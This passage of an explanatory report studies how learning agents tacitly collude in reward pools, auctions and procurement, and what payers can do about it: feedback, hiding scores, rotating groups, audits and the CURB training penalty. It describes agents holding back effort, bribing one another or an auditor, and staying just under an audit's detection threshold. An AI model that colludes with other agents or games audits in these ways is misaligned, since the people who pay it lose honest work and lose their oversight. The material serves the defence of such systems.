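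The payer also has to fine B at least 70. Otherwise, two agents could swap points so that one could report the other and they could split the reward. To make sure it can collect the fine, the payer needs a deposit of at least 70 from every agent, which is seven times the honest payment for a round. Even then, B could offer A part of its future gains to keep quiet. The reward works best when B has no reliable way to pay A over time, since A could take one bribe and report the deal anyway.

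### First-price and second-price auctions

Agents that learn by trial and error can hold back effort without any side contract, and auction experiments show how much payment rules can affect this kind of behavior. The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid in a first-price auction, or the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. Low bids resemble low effort in a pool because each bidder could gain by bidding slightly more, but all of them earn more if they all bid low.

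Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, had two Q-learners bid in first-price and second-price auctions for an item worth 1 to each of them. The programs could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 and had no memory of earlier auctions. In both formats, the one-round Nash equilibrium is for both to bid 0.95. Over 1,000 runs of a million auctions each, the programs ended up bidding 0.95 in second-price auctions, but in first-price auctions the seller's average revenue was only 0.24.

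Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several explanations. When they started the second-price programs at low bids, the bids climbed back to 0.95 as long as the programs experimented enough. Letting programs try only neighbouring bids also didn't change the pattern.

The best-supported explanation is that winners learn to lower their bids in a first-price auction but not in a second-price one. Suppose both programs are bidding 0.30 and one tries 0.60. In a second-price auction, it wins and pays 0.30, and would pay the same with a bid of 0.95, so it has no reason to lower its bid. In a first-price auction, it pays 0.60 and gradually learns that 0.35 is more profitable. The next bid that both first-price programs settle on is therefore likely to be low.

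#### Telling bidders what they missed

The programs in the first-price auctions received no feedback except whether they had won. When Banchio and Skrzypacz also gave them the lowest bid that would have won, the programs could calculate what every other bid would have earned and update all their estimates at once. Bids then rose close to the competitive level. Google began giving advertisers this information in 2019, when it switched its display advertising auctions to the first-price format.

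A payer with a reward pool could do something similar by telling each agent what other levels of effort would have earned in the last round. The memoryless programs that got stuck at an effort of 5, for example, would learn that an effort of 25 would have earned 58.3 instead of 45. An agent could calculate this from its own payment, but many learning programs don't. In laboratory contests, too, students who shared a prize worked harder when they had more information about their rivals.

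The message helps only if the agents' software uses it, and it won't do much about agents that hold back because they fear punishment.

#### How far the auction results apply

The advantage of second-price auctions depends on the bidders' software. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) repeats the two-bidder experiment and finds that the low bids depend on the initial values in the programs' tables. Bids were also significantly higher when a Q-learner faced Exp3, a different learning algorithm.

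*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023) varied many features of the auctions and the bidders at once. When the bidders were Q-learners with fixed values, the auction format had almost no effect on revenue. Second-price auctions raised more revenue with two other learning methods, while first-price auctions raised more when bidders used software that spreads a limited budget over many auctions, as real advertisers' systems often do.

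In Rawat's experiments without budget limits, the number of bidders affected revenue more than any other factor. Moving from the low number of bidders to the high one raised revenue by about 11% of its average with Q-learners and 29% with one of the other methods. A payer who doesn't know which software the agents use may therefore gain more by attracting another competitor than by refining the payment rule. In a crowded pool, however, an extra agent adds little work.

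### Procurement

In procurement, firms compete to sell, and the lowest price wins. In *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game* (Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi, 2024), each firm chooses between a fair price and a higher, collusive one. The firms share a larger profit if they all choose the collusive price, but if any firm chooses the fair price, those that chose the collusive price get nothing.

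The table shows how often all the firms chose the collusive price at the end of training:

| Learning method | Two equal firms | Five equal firms | Five unequal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Multi-agent PPO | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| A version of DQN | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | 58% | 43% | 8% |

Four of the five methods seldom reached the collusive outcome. The exception, UCB, favours actions it has tried less often and makes no random choices, so identical UCB programs tend to make the same moves at the same time. One rarely undercuts the other, so they mostly compare the results when both charge the fair price with the results when both charge the collusive price. Making the firms unequal broke this pattern in groups of five but not in pairs.

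Some of the low figures are close to what random choice would produce, so they aren't evidence of competition. Two firms choosing at random would both pick the collusive price 25% of the time, and five would do so 3% of the time. The DQN programs came close to these rates, and with five firms they all chose the fair price in only 7% of auctions. This does little harm to a buyer, who needs only one firm to offer the fair price, but in a reward pool every agent that holds back reduces the total.

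Programs can collude more successfully when they have more prices to choose from and remember the last round. *AI Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (Tai, 2026) describes two Q-learners that could bid 0, 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1 for contracts that cost them nothing to carry out. The competitive bid was 1/6, but their final bids averaged about 0.6 over 100 runs. In one run that Tai examined, a program that had bid 2/3 would drop to 1/6 if its rival undercut it with 1/2. Adding a third firm lowered the average bid to about 2/6, still twice the competitive level. A buyer therefore can't count on tacit coordination being as hard to reach in such settings as it was in the two-price game.

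### Hiding scores and rotating groups

A payer can also leave the payment rule alone and make it harder for agents to coordinate. The simplest way is to hide rivals' scores. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, tested this with Q-learners in a market where firms choose quantities. Firms could see only the market price, which also varied at random, and not their rivals' output. This reduced collusion but did not eliminate it.

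In a share contest, hiding scores achieves even less, because each agent can work out the total from its payment. Hiding scores does make it harder to tell which agent broke an agreement, which mattered to the fruit pickers and the Gemini agents. The payer could also hide the total by paying for many rounds at once, but honest agents would then be slower to learn which efforts pay, too.

The payer can also keep changing the groups. Pricing programs lost most of their coordination when they met new partners, though they soon recovered it if they could keep learning. In the swap between A and B, a δ of 0.19 is enough to keep B returning A's points if the group is fixed. If the payer instead draws each group of ten at random from 100 agents every round, and agents remember one another, A and B meet in about one round in eleven and the minimum δ rises to 0.71. With a δ of 0.9, the reward needed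 to make A report the deal also falls from 67 to about 12.

Patient agents could therefore still keep up the swap. Rotation works better if the payer also hides who is in each group, so that A and B don't know when they have met again. Rotation can't separate accounts with the same owner if they can secretly recognise each other. It also does little about habits that agents show with any partner, such as language models' willingness to accept a summary instead of a complete log.

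### Audits

An audit can check the scores themselves or look for unusually low output. *Data-Driven Contract Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Collusion Detection* (Aguiar, Venkitasubramaniam and Gupta, 2021) analyses audits of output. In its model, the payer sees each agent's output, which depends partly on luck, and pays less per unit as total output rises. Two agents can then often profit by producing less together, or by having the more able one do all the work and pay the other to stay idle. The payer may be unable to prevent this over a limited number of rounds. If the rounds continue indefinitely, the payer can compare each agent's average output with the competitive level and cut pay if both averages differ from it.

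In the running example, each of two rivals should produce 25 units. Suppose luck adds or subtracts up to 5 units per round, and the payer investigates any agent whose average is more than 2 units from 25. The bound that Aguiar and colleagues use puts the chance of wrongly flagging an honest agent below 0.1% after 100 rounds, but it offers almost no protection after ten.

The main weakness is that the payer must know how much agents would produce if they competed. If costs rise by 10%, honest agents cut their effort to 22.7 and the audit flags them both. Colluders who understand the test can reduce their effort to just above 23 indefinitely without being flagged.

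Checking scores avoids this problem but costs more, so a payer would usually check only a sample. If it examines one account in ten, only a penalty of more than 60 deters an agent that gains 6.7 by inflating its score. The auditor may also be open to bribery, like Tirole's supervisor. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) points out that an agent may even pay a supervisor in advance not to look, which leaves no false report to discover later. A payer can protect itself by occasionally giving the auditor work that the payer already knows is faulty.

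### Penalising retaliation during training

If the payer controls how the agents learn, it can try to stop them from learning to punish. Sivachandran and Paleja's method, CURB, does this by subtracting a penalty from an agent's reward if the agent acts differently after its rival cheats than after its rival cooperates.

The size of the difference is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probability of each action. Suppose an agent chooses low effort 90% of the time after its rival holds back, but 20% of the time after its rival works hard. The probability of high effort then rises from 10% to 80%, so the distance is (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.7. With a penalty strength of 0.5, the agent loses 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 from its reward, on a scale where 1 is its share of the monopoly profit.

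Agents that never react to each other could still get stuck at high prices, so CURB also trains them on made-up experiences in which one agent cheats and its rival doesn't react.

In Calvano and colleagues' two-firm market, CURB reduced the average profit gain from 88% to 0.3% with a penalty strength of 0.2. Its penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and its made-up experiences alone did almost nothing. With three firms, CURB needed a penalty strength of 0.5. It also worked in a market where firms choose quantities, and with neural networks instead of tables.

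Sivachandran and Paleja prove, for two players only, that a large enough penalty rules out agreements based on punishment. The penalty worked in experiments at strengths of 0.5 or less, but the proof doesn't cover those cases because it requires a strength of at least about 1 in this market. The method also assumes that Q-learners keep prices high through punishment, which the later tests of trained pairs call into question.

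A reward pool raises a further difficulty for CURB, because an agent's best effort depends on what its rivals do, even when punishment plays no part. When its partner's effort rises from 1 to 9, a purely self-interested agent raises its own from 9 to 21. CURB would penalise that ordinary competitive response as if it were retaliation, so it might slow the learning that leads agents to compete.

The biggest practical obstacle to using CURB is that it changes the agents' own learning rule. A company that trains all the agents in its pool could use it, but a payer dealing with independent agents can't make them install it. Sivachandran and Paleja also tested a rule that such a payer could impose, in which a platform uses price to decide which seller customers see. Programs trained under this rule had a profit gain of only 7% when they later competed in the ordinary market, though one charged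 1.45 on average and the other 1.72.
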